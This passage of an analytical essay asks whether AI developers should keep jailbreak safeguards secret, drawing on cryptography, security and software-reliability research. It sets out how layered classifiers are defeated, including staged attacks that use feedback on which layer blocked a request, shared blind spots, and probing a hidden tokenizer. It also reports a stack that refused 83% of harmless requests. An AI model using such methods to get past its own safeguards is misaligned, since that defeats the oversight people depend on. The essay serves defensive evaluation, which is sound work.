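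In a reply on that list, Barry Fitzgerald raised a point that the model leaves out. He argued that supporters of free software ask for disclosure of programs that people have received, and that someone who writes a program but never distributes it owes nobody an explanation of how it works. By that standard, a company that keeps its classifier on its own servers breaks no norm of the open source movement. Fitzgerald also thought that people eventually extract the secrets of any system they can interact with, if the secrets are interesting enough.

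### Anderson's argument that openness helps both sides equally

Swire treats how much disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders as separate quantities. In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, argued that the two are equal under certain assumptions. He used reliability growth theory, which describes how systems fail less often as testers find and remove faults.

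The reasoning is short. In a large system with many faults, the rate at which someone finds a new one falls roughly in inverse proportion to the amount of earlier testing. After testing for a time *t*, the rate is about *K*/*t*, where *K* is a constant. Now suppose that opening the system makes everyone's search λ times as fast. The testers have done the equivalent of λ*t* of testing, which lowers the rate for a given amount of searching to *K*/(λ*t*). But attackers search λ times as fast too, so their rate of success is:

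λ × *K*/(λ*t*) = *K*/*t*

If openness doubles the speed at which both attackers and defenders work, the remaining faults are half as easy to find but attackers get twice as many tries, so the two effects cancel.

The theorem in *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)* (Anderson, 2005) alarmed some readers because they took it to mean that open systems are never better than closed ones. As the title says, the equivalence holds in an ideal world. The result is most useful as a starting point, since anyone who thinks openness or secrecy is better has to say which of its assumptions fails.

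Timing can break the symmetry in favour of secrecy. The calculation assumes that defenders have had the faster search since testing began. If a company tests a system in secret for a year and then opens it, attackers speed up immediately, while the benefit to defenders builds up slowly. With λ equal to 2, the attackers' success rate doubles on the first day. After another year of testing at the new speed, it is still a third higher than if the system had stayed closed. The gap shrinks as testing continues, but a developer that releases a new model every few months may replace each one before the gap becomes small.

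*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks*, an empirical study of attacks on software weaknesses, found that full disclosure of a weakness made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did. Full disclosure also raised the risk of a first attack after the report. However, the study covers the publication of specific flaws, and publishing a system's design may have different effects.

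Other failures of the assumptions favour openness. The symmetry requires that someone repairs the faults that testers find, and a company that can hide its faults has less reason to repair them quickly. It also requires that secrecy slows testers and attackers equally. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) presents a game-theoretic model in which secrecy slows them unequally, because it changes who chooses to look for faults.

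In Park and Park's model, well-meaning hackers report the flaws they find and malicious ones exploit or sell them. Malicious hackers tend to earn more from a flaw, and a closed system costs more to examine than an open one. In an example with one open system, one closed system and two equally skilled hackers, the well-meaning hacker gains 1 from finding a flaw first, the malicious one gains 10, and examining the closed system costs 2. The well-meaning hacker will never examine the closed system, because the cost exceeds the reward. The malicious hacker chooses the closed system, because the gain there would be 8, compared with an expected 5 from competing for the flaw in the open one. Park and Park prove more generally that, with many hackers and many systems, a closed system is more likely in equilibrium than an open one to have its flaws found first by someone malicious.

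Park and Park's proof assumes a sufficiently large number of hackers, including at least some well-meaning ones who can examine open systems at no cost. They acknowledge that the result does not immediately carry over if everyone faces even a small cost, although they still expect open systems to be safer in practice. Their definition of openness also includes paying researchers and promising not to sue them. A company can therefore act on much of their argument by offering bounties and legal protection to good-faith testers, while keeping its classifier's threshold secret.

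### Pavlovic's defence of obscurity

In *Gaming security by obscurity*, Dusko Pavlovic (2011) argues against Kerckhoffs's principle using a distinction from game theory. In a game of imperfect information, such as idealised poker, players know each other's habits and preferences but cannot see each other's cards. In a game of incomplete information, they don't know the habits and preferences either. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as a game of imperfect information, in which the key is the hidden card and the system's design is public. Pavlovic thinks security is really a game of incomplete information, so a defender can improve its odds both by studying the attacker and by obscuring its own behaviour.

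Pavlovic supports the claim with a toy game in which two sides push against each other's borders. A defender who only reacts to each push eventually loses, because the attacker can surround the territory and see where it is weakest. But a defender who starts with enough territory wins in the long run by giving up a little ground to draw the attacker in and watch how they move. A company that monitors accounts uses a similar strategy when it lets a suspicious user continue for a while to learn the user's methods. Pavlovic admits that the attacker in his game takes every bait, which real attackers do not.

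Some of his everyday examples are more convincing. A child-proof lock has no key and works only because a toddler cannot figure out the mechanism. Every DVD had to contain the key for players to be able to play it, so the copy protection relied on hiding where the key was. This stopped most people but not skilled ones. The encryption was also so weak that any computer fast enough to play a DVD could find the key within 18 seconds by trying every possibility.

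Obscurity may help more against novices than against experts, which suits developers who mainly want to keep novices away from biological weapons. But a novice can use a jailbreak that an expert has published.

Pavlovic's most original proposal requires less secrecy than his title suggests. He concedes that a program's workings are hard to hide and easy to reverse engineer, so he assumes attackers can read the system's code. Working out an attack should still be hard. He measures this difficulty by the "logical distance" from a system *S* to an attack *A*. Among the shortest programs that turn the code of *S* into the code of *A*, it is the number of steps the fastest one takes. A system is logically secure if this distance is large for every attack. The distance in the other direction can be small, so that a defender who sees an attack can quickly derive a better system from it.

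He illustrates this with an imaginary cipher that nobody could break without also proving that P ≠ NP, a conjecture that the best mathematicians have failed to prove. The attack might be easy to run once someone had found it. The obscurity lies in an undiscovered idea, so the cipher's owner could publish the whole design.

Jailbreaks are partly like this, since many are easy to use but hard to invent. But Pavlovic gives no method for building a logically secure system and leaves parts of the formal theory to future work. Nobody can yet calculate the logical distance between a classifier and the easiest attack on it. Pavlovic argues well that defenders should study and mislead attackers, but his paper only weakly supports relying on a hidden design, because he expects attackers to uncover it.

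### A small test: the tokenizer of Claude 3

A language model's tokenizer splits text into tokens. Anthropic had distributed an earlier tokenizer with its Python software kit, but when it released the Claude 3 models in 2024, it did not publish their tokenizer. In *Is this for claude 3?*, an online discussion started by krrish-litellm, a user asked whether the earlier tokenizer still applied, and the answer was that it probably did not.

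Rando and Tramèr soon recovered part of the Claude 3 tokenizer. In *The Worst (But Only) Claude 3 Tokenizer*, they asked the model to repeat a piece of text and watched how the answer arrived over the network. Anthropic's service sent one token at a time, so they could see where the tokenizer had split the text. They checked this by limiting the answer to one token and then to two, and by comparing their token counts with Anthropic's. Anthropic's count was always three higher, possibly because it included markers for the start and end of the text. The researchers published their code and invited others to contribute the tokens they found.

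In Swire's terms, almost everything favoured the people probing the system. Attempts took little effort, and the results were easy to share. From each attempt, they learned exactly how a whole piece of text was split into tokens, which is far more than they would learn from a filter blocking a request. Still, the secret was not completely lost. Rando and Tramèr described their tool as probably the least efficient tokenizer anyone had built, and they thought it was a close approximation but were not sure how faithful it was.

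This secrecy had no obvious security benefit. A tokenizer is not a safeguard, and Rando and Tramèr believed that their tool exposed no proprietary information. The complete vocabulary remained hidden, and it might have had some value to a competitor. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes between keeping something secret because disclosure would help attackers and doing so because it would help rivals. Researchers whose experiments depended on how the model splits text had to pay for tokens to find out.

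Anthropic has since made part of this information easier to get. It offers a service that counts tokens for any Claude model, and Willison used it to build a tool that compares models. As far as he could tell, Claude Opus 4.7 was the first to change the tokenizer. Outsiders then began to work out how the new one behaved by sending it test strings. Notes on kb.iter.ca (2026), dated 16 April, record that a string of 80,000 x's came to 80,011 tokens, whereas the old tokenizer had grouped the letters in fours. A Python package called ctok now estimates token counts for models from Claude 3 to Fable 5. It uses one vocabulary for Claude 3 to Opus 4.6 and another from Opus 4.7 onwards, and it does not yet account for small differences in Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

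The tokenizer change in Opus 4.7 had the same effect as the newly dug pits in Swire's example. The old reconstruction no longer matched, but outsiders could start a new one using Anthropic's own token-counting service. A hidden classifier should stay secret longer than the tokenizer did, because each answer reveals less about it and its owner can ban people who probe it.

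## The case against: open design and simple, checkable systems

Cryptographers and computer scientists objected to secret designs long before anyone deployed a language model. They had seen armies lose codebooks and operating systems run for years with unnoticed flaws. Critics of today's safeguards still use the same arguments, although not all of those arguments apply to a classifier.

### Kerckhoffs and the captured codebook

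Auguste Kerckhoffs, in *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), surveyed the ciphers of his day and listed six requirements for one that an army could use indefinitely:

1. The enemy must be unable to break it in practice, even if a mathematician could in theory.
2. It must not require secrecy, and it must do no harm if it falls into enemy hands.
3. Its users must be able to remember the key without written notes, and to change it whenever they like.
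4. It must work by telegraph.
5. It must be portable, and one person must be able to operate it.
6. It must be easy to use, without a long list of rules.

Kerckhoffs wrote that everyone accepted the last three of his requirements, but not the first three. He used "secrecy" in the second requirement to mean the material parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and machines. An army has to give these to many officers, and any of them may lose a copy in battle, so the system can leak without a traitor. An army that worries about leaks will give the system only to its commanders-in-chief, which makes it much less useful. Kerckhoffs condemned the French army's code dictionary for this reason. He even rejected an Austrian colonel's cipher that seemed unbreakable after recent improvements, because it worked only as long as it stayed secret.

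Some of Kerckhoffs's contemporaries argued that wartime orders matter for only a few hours, so a cipher that takes three or four hours to break is good enough, especially if the army can change the key. Kerckhoffs replied that some messages matter for longer, such as one from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it, and that an enemy who has broken one message can instantly read every other message in the same key. He considered changing keys essential, but did not think an army could count on doing it throughout a long campaign.

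An expert may need hours to find a universal jailbreak, but reusing it takes almost no time until the developer fixes the weakness.

Kerckhoffs also favoured openness because officers who had learned to break ciphers would make fewer mistakes when using them. He was astonished that French scholars recommended ciphers which a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve within an hour, and he partly blamed the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He described a coded message that reached the war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who held the key was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try it without the key, and the officer solved it in a few hours. Kerckhoffs wanted the army to give up secret methods and adopt a method that military schools could teach openly, even if neighbouring countries copied it.

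### Shannon's informed enemy

Claude Shannon built a similar idea into a mathematical theory in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949). He defined a secrecy system as a set of transformations, one for each key. To send a message *M*, the sender picks key *i* with probability *p*ᵢ and transmits the cryptogram *E* = *T*ᵢ*M*. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows every transformation and every probability but not which key the sender picked.

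Shannon expected readers to object that real codebreakers often don't know which system they face. He replied in part that the theory can count this ignorance as part of the key. If a codebreaker cannot tell which of three equally likely types of cipher the sender used, and each type has the same number of keys, hiding the type triples the number of possibilities. That is a small factor compared with the 26! keys, or about 4 × 10²⁶, of a simple substitution cipher, which replaces each letter of the alphabet with another. Shannon also called his assumption that the enemy knows the system "pessimistic and hence safe", and realistic in the long run, because the enemy will probably find out the system.

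Assuming that the attacker knows how a cipher works also makes it possible to calculate how strong the cipher is. Shannon estimated that about 30 intercepted letters of an English message are enough to leave essentially one solution to a simple substitution cipher. The cipher is much weaker than its enormous number of keys suggests, and analysts can show this only because they know exactly how it works.

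In Shannon's theory, a system with only one possible key has no secrecy, because the enemy knows as much as the intended reader. A hidden classifier has some, because attackers don't know which of many possible decision rules the company chose. But the company applies the same rule to every customer, and nobody knows how to assign probabilities to the possible rules the way Shannon did for keys.

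### Systems small enough to inspect

Saltzer and Schroeder, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), extended the argument from ciphers to computers shared by many users. They described security as a negative requirement, meaning that the system has to prevent every unauthorised use. Anyone who wants to prove it secure must therefore show that they have anticipated every threat. Ordinary use reveals few gaps, because most users never try anything forbidden. Saltzer and Schroeder thought testing sample cases "provides almost no information" for the same reason.

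Saltzer and Schroeder argued for economy of mechanism, the principle that a design should be as small and simple as possible. If testing cannot find the gaps in a system's protection, people have to inspect the software line by line and examine the hardware, which is practical only for a small design. In most operating systems of the time, the parts that enforced protection were mixed in with a much larger body of software. Saltzer and Schroeder said this made certification "impossibly complex".

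With open design, protection depends only on keys or passwords, so the owner can show the mechanism to many reviewers without weakening it, and sceptical customers can judge for themselves whether it is adequate. Saltzer and Schroeder also considered it unrealistic to keep any widely distributed system secret.

A classifier that blocks only what it recognises as harmful goes against another of their eight principles, fail-safe defaults. Under this principle, a system should refuse access unless it has a reason to allow it, because a mistake will then usually lock out a legitimate user, who will complain. If the system instead allows everything it has no reason to refuse, a mistake will usually let in someone it should have kept out, possibly without anyone noticing. An access tier for vetted users is closer to what the principle recommends.

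One of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles supports layering. They recommended mechanisms that need two keys, held by different people or programs, so that no single accident or deception can defeat them. Two filters provide similar protection only if the same trick does not defeat both.

Saltzer and Schroeder did not treat these principles as absolute. They thought a design that breaks one deserves careful review, to make sure the designers have dealt with the resulting problem or that it doesn't matter.

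### The argument applied to language models

Javier Rando, Jie Zhang, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr made a related case about language models in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*, released in February 2025 and published by the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026. Rando and Carlini work at Anthropic, and the paper cites that company's classifiers as an example of a complex defence. Their criticism is therefore hard to dismiss as outsiders' hostility, though it rests on published research rather than inside knowledge.

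The four researchers begin with the lack of a principled defence for language models. Earlier work on attacks dealt mainly with image classifiers. In a typical problem, the attacker could change each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range and succeeded if the classifier gave the wrong label. Because the attacker's limits and success were exactly defined, researchers could prove that some defences worked within those limits and test others with attacks that used full knowledge of the system. A harmful answer has no exact definition, and a person attacking a language model can write anything. Developers train models on known attacks, add classifiers or randomly alter the input, but nobody can formally quantify the security of the resulting systems.

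The paper then says that companies increasingly rely on complex defences and security through obscurity. Its evidence that they rely on obscurity is thin. It cites Rando and Tramèr (2024), most likely for their reconstruction of the Claude 3 tokenizer, but a tokenizer is not a safeguard. The system cards are better evidence, because OpenAI and Anthropic leave thresholds and other settings out of them.

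*Position* grants that this approach has had "clear benefits in protecting users from harmful content", but objects that complexity and secrecy prevent evaluations from being rigorous, reproducible and adaptive, as good evaluations need to be. A rigorous evaluation defines exactly what counts as failure and looks for the worst case. A reproducible one lets another laboratory repeat the test on the same system, which is impossible if the developer has changed the system without announcing it. An adaptive one requires testers who know how the defence works, because testers who don't may fail to break even a weak defence.

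The paper concludes that the apparent gains in safety "may come at the cost of genuine security understanding". It adds, citing Swire among others, that keeping researchers from analysing systems has led to serious breaches before. However, Swire's model also favours secrecy in some situations.

| Premise | Kind of claim | What would weaken it |
|---|---|---|
| No one has a principled defence against jailbreaks | Partly empirical, partly about definitions | An exact definition of harm, or a defence that provably works against a realistic range of attacks |
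| Companies rely on complexity and secrecy | Empirical | Evidence that their safeguards work equally well against attackers who know the details |
| The approach protects users | Empirical | Equal rates of harmful answers with and without the extra safeguards |
| It prevents rigorous, reproducible and adaptive evaluation | Mostly empirical | Independent teams running adaptive attacks on the same identified version and getting the same results |
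| Without such evaluation, nobody really understands how secure a system is | About what counts as knowledge | An argument that weaker evidence is enough for the decision at hand |
| Excluding researchers has led to serious breaches | Empirical | Evidence that the breaches had other causes |

The argument depends most on the premise about knowledge, because someone could accept the other premises and still think that a record of few failures is enough to know that a system is reasonably safe. The four researchers distrust such records partly because the original tests of some defences overestimated their robustness. That is a good reason to doubt a developer's first results, but the doubt should shrink if skilled attackers keep failing over a long period.

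One part of the paper's case has weakened since 2025. The paper argued that defenders could not search for strong attacks automatically, because humans were still better than automated methods at finding worst cases. The automated technique that the UK AI Security Institute announced in February 2026 suggests that this is changing. If such techniques become reliable and widely available, researchers could test even a hidden system more thoroughly than the paper suggested, though they would still need to know which version they had tested.

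*Position* recommends more work on small, exactly defined problems where researchers can measure progress. This is an attempt to recover some of the benefits Saltzer and Schroeder sought from simple design. But the paper concedes that even the image problem remains unsolved after a decade of research, so narrow problems may be easier to study and still be hard to solve.

### Does it matter that a classifier has no key?

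Defenders of secret safeguards can reply that Kerckhoffs and Shannon wrote about ciphers, and that a classifier, unlike a cipher, has no key. People who fight online abuse often treat the decision rule as the secret. David Freeman, an engineer at Facebook, listed "How do we stop adversaries from learning our classifiers?" among the problems in his description of a talk on the subject.

This is a good answer to anyone who demands that companies publish their classifiers simply because cryptographers publish ciphers, but it doesn't refute Kerckhoffs's reasons. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, point out that people often forget the third requirement, that users must be able to replace the key, and how it interacts with the second. Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, derives a more general rule from the two, that every secret is a possible point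 of failure, so a system should have as few as possible and they should be easy to replace. The rule can be applied to classifiers. A company can replace a leaked threshold in minutes, but a weakness that comes from the training data may survive several rounds of retraining.

A classifier is at less risk of theft than a codebook was, because it stays on the company's own servers. Kerckhoffs worried about officers carrying secret material into battle, and Saltzer and Schroeder worried about systems with many copies in circulation. With a classifier, outsiders learn its secrets mainly by using it.

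Economy of mechanism does not depend on keys, so it still applies to a defence that has none. But critics cannot easily satisfy the principle either, because a neural network may contain billions of learned numbers that nobody can read line by line as a programmer reads software. Publishing these numbers would let outsiders design stronger tests and give attackers the same advantage, but it would not make the classifier simple enough to inspect as Saltzer and Schroeder intended. Openness is more useful for the ordinary software around the model. An engineer reading that code could find a fault like the one that let the model continue a flagged answer in Anthropic's first bug bounty.

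Some safeguards, such as identity checks and access tiers, do have keys, in the form of passwords and other credentials that the company can cancel. The older rule applies to these almost unchanged, so a company should be able to explain how its vetting system works without letting an unvetted person in.

### Having secrets and depending on them

Another reply is that Kerckhoffs allowed a system to be secret as long as it did not need to be, which fits the wording of his second requirement. An online article on *Kerckhoffs' Principle* gives the example of Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers at first did not know how its keyboard was connected to its rotors, and this slowed them down even though the connection was not part of the key.

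Many supporters of openness accept that obscurity can help but object to relying on it. In *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025) apply the experience of computer security to AI. They agree that a well-built system may be harder to attack if its owner doesn't reveal how it works, but they argue that relying on this is risky and can create a false sense of security. *Security Through Obscurity*, a post from the Purdue University research centre CERIAS, is by a writer who takes some of the blame for popularising the slogan "no security through obscurity". He argues that obscurity does make attacks harder and may expose attackers, who have to probe the system first. But he warns companies not to use it as their main protection, since an attacker who discovers the secret without being noticed can exploit it for a long time.

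The distinction is sound, although Kerckhoffs went further when he told the army to give up secret methods. It also means the company must show that its safeguards would hold up well after a leak. The best evidence would come from tests by skilled people who know everything an attacker might learn. The company could run these tests confidentially and publish the results without the details.

The layered stack that McKenzie and colleagues built depended heavily on hiding which layer had blocked a request. A commercial stack may depend less on hiding such details, and its developer could find out by testing it against attackers who know them and attackers who don't.

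Even a successful test of this kind would not fully answer the objection in *Position*. Secrecy prevents outsiders from designing adaptive attacks and repeating each other's results, even when the safeguards are strong without it. A company can therefore meet Kerckhoffs's second requirement while outsiders cannot confirm that it has.

### Lower risk instead of proof

The strongest reply is that developers are trying to lower risk, not to prove that their systems are secure. Safeguards that stop most novices who want help with a biological weapon are worth having even without such a proof.

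The older writers also accepted imperfect security. Kerckhoffs asked for a cipher that the enemy could not break in practice, and said that mathematical certainty was impossible under his conditions. Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles because nobody knew how to build a flawless system. They also discussed the work factor, which compares the effort an attack takes with the attacker's resources. For example, a four-letter password has 26⁴, or 456,976, possibilities, which may be enough against someone typing guesses at a terminal but not against a computer that can try a million per second.

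Such a comparison requires an estimate of the attacker's work, which Saltzer and Schroeder warned is very hard to make when the attacker is looking for a mistake in the design instead of guessing a password. An attacker looking for a jailbreak is also looking for a mistake in the design.

A filter can have a low failure rate on ordinary requests and still fail against a determined attacker. Suppose testers draw 10,000 harmful requests at random from a large collection and the filter misses none. They can then be 95% confident that it misses less than about 0.03% of the collection. But they have learned very little about how it would perform against an attacker who ignores the collection and looks for the one kind of request that the filter handles badly. *Position* likewise says that developers may have improved average security while barely improving worst-case security.

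The claim about the worst case now looks too pessimistic. The UK AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, but the time its experts needed has risen sharply, which suggests that the worst case is now considerably harder to reach. A developer can also use the extra time to change its filters, whereas Kerckhoffs's commanders could not count on changing their keys during a campaign.

Developers can therefore justify their safeguards without proof, but they need a measurement that others have reason to believe. Hall and colleagues recommend a practice that security engineers use for systems too complex to model completely, which is to publish a threat model listing the attackers and conditions the system should withstand and those it does not cover. The developer of a chat service could state that its safeguards should stop a novice working alone for a week but are not expected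 to stop a team of experts. Outsiders would then know which claim to test, even if they didn't know how the classifier worked.

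## How much layers and secrecy add to an attacker's work

The product formula for layered defences holds only if the layers err independently. Suppose that three layers each miss 5% of attacks, and that 2% of attacks fall in a blind spot that all three share. Those 2% get through however many such layers the developer adds. Almost none of the other attacks get past all three layers, so the stack misses about 2% of attacks, compared with 0.0125% if the layers were independent. Out of 8,000 attacks, about 160 succeed instead of one.

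| Layers, each missing 5% of attacks | Missed by the whole stack if the layers err independently | Missed by the whole stack if all layers share a 2% blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.25% | 2.09% |
| 3 | 0.0125% | 2.003% |
| 4 | 0.0006% | 2.0001% |

With the blind spot, adding a second layer still cuts misses by more than half. A third removes less than 5% of the remaining misses, and a fourth removes almost none.

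The UK AI Security Institute notes that the monitoring model may be weaker than the model it protects, and may not understand a language that the stronger model does. Two filters built from the same weak model would then share a blind spot for harmful requests in that language. The 2% in the table also holds only if attacks arrive at random, but someone who has found the blind spot will use it for every request.

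### Twenty-seven programs and a million tests

Engineers faced this problem long before language models, when they tried to make critical software safer by writing it more than once. In N-version programming, separate programmers write N versions of a program from one specification, and the system runs them all and uses the majority answer. The Airbus A310 used a related method for its slats and flaps, running two programs side by side and disconnecting the system if their outputs differed too much. Some advocates argued that each version could be less reliable than a single program would have to be, because the vote would compensate. Developers who combine several imperfect filters similarly assume that the combination will make up for the weaknesses of each filter.

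Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether programs written separately fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote the part of a simple anti-missile system that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each program had to pass 200 random tests to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran the 27 accepted programs on a million random tests, which they estimated was equivalent to about twenty years of operation. They compared the answers with those of another program that had already been through several million tests.

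Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst was right more than 99% of the time. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, compared with about 126 if they had failed independently at their observed rates. On two of the tests, eight programs failed at once.

The students had made the same mistakes without copying from their neighbours, since the shared faults that Knight and Leveson analysed all involved programs from both universities. To decide whether three points lay on a straight line, for example, more than one programmer checked for an angle of zero but forgot that an angle of 180 degrees also makes a straight line. The student with the most experience of this kind of software wrote a program that shared several faults with others.

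Knight and Leveson offer two possible explanations. Some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone, or ordinary testing may remove unusual mistakes more easily than common ones. The second is a particular problem for layered safeguards. Developers test each filter before launch and fix the weaknesses they find, so those that remain may disproportionately be ones that all the filters share.

The experiment covered one fairly small program, and Knight and Leveson concluded only that redundancy may provide less reliability than the independence formula predicts, not that it is useless. Supporters of N-version programming criticised the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused some of them of describing it inaccurately. The main limitation for a comparison with jailbreaks is that the tests were random, whereas an attacker on a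 layered stack deliberately looks for inputs that defeat several layers at once.

Independence is also hard to establish by testing. Butler and Finelli, working at NASA, argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extremely low failure rates that life-critical software needs. Even a much less demanding claim takes a lot of testing. To be 95% confident that a stack misses fewer than one attack in 8,000, testers would have to try about 24,000 attacks with no successes.

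### Do the safeguards of language models fail together?

Many safeguards are language models, and language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared the answers of different models on three datasets, the largest covering 349 models. When two models were both wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer to more than 99.8% of the questions both got wrong, although the companies had announced no connection. More accurate models gave matching wrong answers more often. The questions came from ordinary tests and were not harmful requests, but the result suggests that a developer who improves every filter may also be making the filters more alike.

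For two layers, the effect of correlation has an exact formula. If the layers miss shares *m*₁ and *m*₂ of attacks, and φ is the correlation between their misses, then:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + φ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

When φ is 0, the joint miss rate is the product of the two layers' miss rates. If both layers miss 5% and φ is 0.3, they jointly miss about 1.7%, nearly seven times the 0.25% that the product gives. That is still only about a third of what one layer would miss alone, so a correlated layer can be worth having.

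Two studies from 2026 measured this correlation in safeguards. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards for AI agents, which are models that carry out actions such as deleting files or sending data. Each safeguard read a proposed action and decided whether to allow it. One was a set of 174 fixed rules that match patterns in the text, and four others were language models acting as judges. Yang ran them on 560 actions that they should have blocked.

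Two of the judges each missed 10.5% of these actions. If their errors had been independent, 1.1% of the actions would have got past both judges, but 5.2% did. The rules alone missed more, 13.4%, yet the rules and one of the judges together missed only 1.3%, almost exactly what we would expect if their errors were independent.

Yang converts such results into the number of independent layers that would protect equally well. If *P* is the share of attacks that the whole stack misses and *g* is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates, this number is ln *P* / ln *g*. For the three layers with the shared blind spot at the start of this section, it is about 1.3. Yang's pairs of judges were equivalent to 1.2 to 1.4 independent layers, and all four judges together were equivalent to 1.65. The rules combined with any one judge were equivalent to 1.9 to 2.1.

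These figures use Yang's stricter count, in which passing an action to a human reviewer does not count as stopping it. Every combination of the rules with a single judge let through fewer actions (7 to 14 of the 560) than the four judges did together (19). Adding a judge from another company helped little. Yang also added a set of rules to the rule layer. In a test of that layer alone, this would have looked like a clear improvement because it cut the layer's misses by a fifth, but the added rules caught nothing that a panel of three judges had let through.

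Developers should be cautious about copying this design. The rules were shaped partly by two of Yang's three collections of actions, and on the third they missed 53%. Yang acknowledges that the numbers were also too small to prove that the rules and the judges err independently. Nobody in the study adapted an attack to the safeguards, and Yang points out that an attacker who knows the rules can write an action that none of them matches. So the rules, the layer that added the most in these tests, would lose much of their value if they leaked, which is a reason to keep such rules secret.

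In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) put seven safeguards around Vicuna-7B, a small and weakly protected model from 2023. They then tried to obtain answers to 100 harmful requests, using attacks designed with knowledge of the defences. Without safeguards, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time. A classifier that reads both requests and answers cut this to 3% alone. All seven safeguards together cut it to 2%, a difference too small to credit to the other six.

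The two researchers then removed the strong classifier to test the remaining six layers. They estimated in advance that the stack would fail on 47% of requests, the share on which attacks had beaten every layer separately. This estimate allowed for overlap between the layers, but it was still too low. Their attacks on the whole six-layer stack succeeded 57% of the time. The best of the six layers had let through 65% on its own, so adding the other five lowered the rate by about seven percentage points. On a better protected model, Llama 2, the estimate was 1.3% and the measured rate was 6.3%.

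Part of the explanation is that several layers did little or nothing against these attacks. Of 800 attack prompts, two layers blocked none and two others blocked 7 and 30. These layers fail together because each fails on nearly every prompt. Another part is that some harmful answers are easier to get than others, whichever safeguard is in place. When Alotaibi and Ahmed ran the same attack several times against the unprotected model, it succeeded on much the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. No pair of safeguards was measurably more correlated than that. Choosing safeguards that work by different methods may therefore help less than a developer hopes, because the overlap can come from the requests and the underlying model.

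The stack also refused far more harmless requests than its individual layers did. On a set of harmless requests that resembled the harmful ones, the unprotected model refused 8% and the seven-layer stack refused 83%. Only 60% were refused by at least one layer working alone, so the layers must have interfered with each other.

No company would sell such a product, and the exact figures are probably a poor guide to commercial systems. The strong classifier let through 3% of the first type of attack but 19% of a second type, which used about a thirtieth of the effort. A developer who had tested only the first type would have thought that one layer was nearly sufficient.

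Neither study contradicts Anthropic's finding that a probe and a classifier complement each other better than two classifiers do. But all these results depend on the attacks the testers used, so a developer needs to attack the whole stack and can't rely on each layer's separate score.

### Searching for a way through

Correlation determines how many layers a given attack defeats. An attacker also has to find the attack, and secrecy matters most during this search.

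Suppose a model has three layers of defence, each of which fails against one try in 100. If attackers can see which layer stopped them, they can get past the first layer, keep what worked, and move on to the next. Each layer takes about 100 tries, so the whole search takes about 300. If they can see only whether the whole attempt succeeded, a single try has to defeat all three layers. The chance of that is one in a million, so they need a million tries on average.

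| Layers | Average tries if the attacker sees which layer blocked | Average tries if only complete success is visible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | 200 | 10,000 |
| 3 | 300 | 1,000,000 |

If an attacker has probability *q* of getting past each of *k* layers, the search takes *k*/*q* tries when the attacker can see which layer blocked them and 1/*q*ᵏ when they can't. With *q* at 1/100, a new layer adds 100 tries if the feedback is visible but multiplies the work by 100 if it is hidden. A company that adds layers but tells users which one blocked them therefore gets much less protection than it might expect, and hiding the feedback adds no protection if there is only one layer.

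Real systems break all of this calculation's assumptions to some extent. It assumes that what gets past one layer still works after the attacker adds what gets past the next. In practice the parts can interfere, and the step-by-step search then takes more than 300 tries. It also assumes that the attacker guesses blindly, but a skilled attacker starts with better guesses or practises on a similar system, and may need far fewer than a million tries.

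A weakness that all three layers share removes most of the benefit of hiding the feedback. If one try in 5,000 hits such a weakness, the attacker needs about 5,000 tries even with the feedback hidden, and does not have to solve the layers separately.

Finally, the calculation assumes that the layers stay the same and that the company lets the attacker continue. Suppose the company closes any account after 100 blocked requests. An attacker who needs 300 tries would need about three accounts, while one who needs a million would need about 10,000. Hiding the feedback can therefore make an attack easier to notice by forcing a longer search, though it does not stop the attack.

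### The STACK study

The most direct evidence on hidden feedback comes from *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2025), the full paper on the layered stack mentioned in earlier sections. The researchers, mainly from FAR.AI and the UK AI Security Institute, built their own stack because outsiders could not study a commercial one in this detail, and they released it for others to use.

Their pipeline protected Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, with one classifier for requests and another for answers. They first tried models that companies had released specifically as safeguards, the best of which was Google's ShieldGemma. Surprisingly, an ordinary Google model, Gemma 2, did better when given instructions and a few examples, even though Google had built ShieldGemma from the same underlying model.

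McKenzie and colleagues set the thresholds so that each pipeline refused 15% of harmless requests, compared with about 0.05% for Anthropic's newer filters. They call this rate impractically high and chose it knowing that it favoured the defender. Other features of the experiment favoured the attacker. The classifiers were probably much smaller than those in commercial products and, unlike Anthropic's, had not been trained on large collections of generated attacks.

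The team then tested the pipeline on ClearHarm, a set of requests that have no plausible innocent purpose. An answer counted as a success only if the grader gave it the highest score for harmfulness. The strongest standard attack failed on every request, with up to 40 attempts at each, so a developer who stopped testing there could have reported an attack success rate of zero.

The team's staged attack, which dealt with the layers one at a time, succeeded on 71% of these requests when the testers could see which layer had blocked them and on 33% when they prepared the attack on a substitute pipeline.

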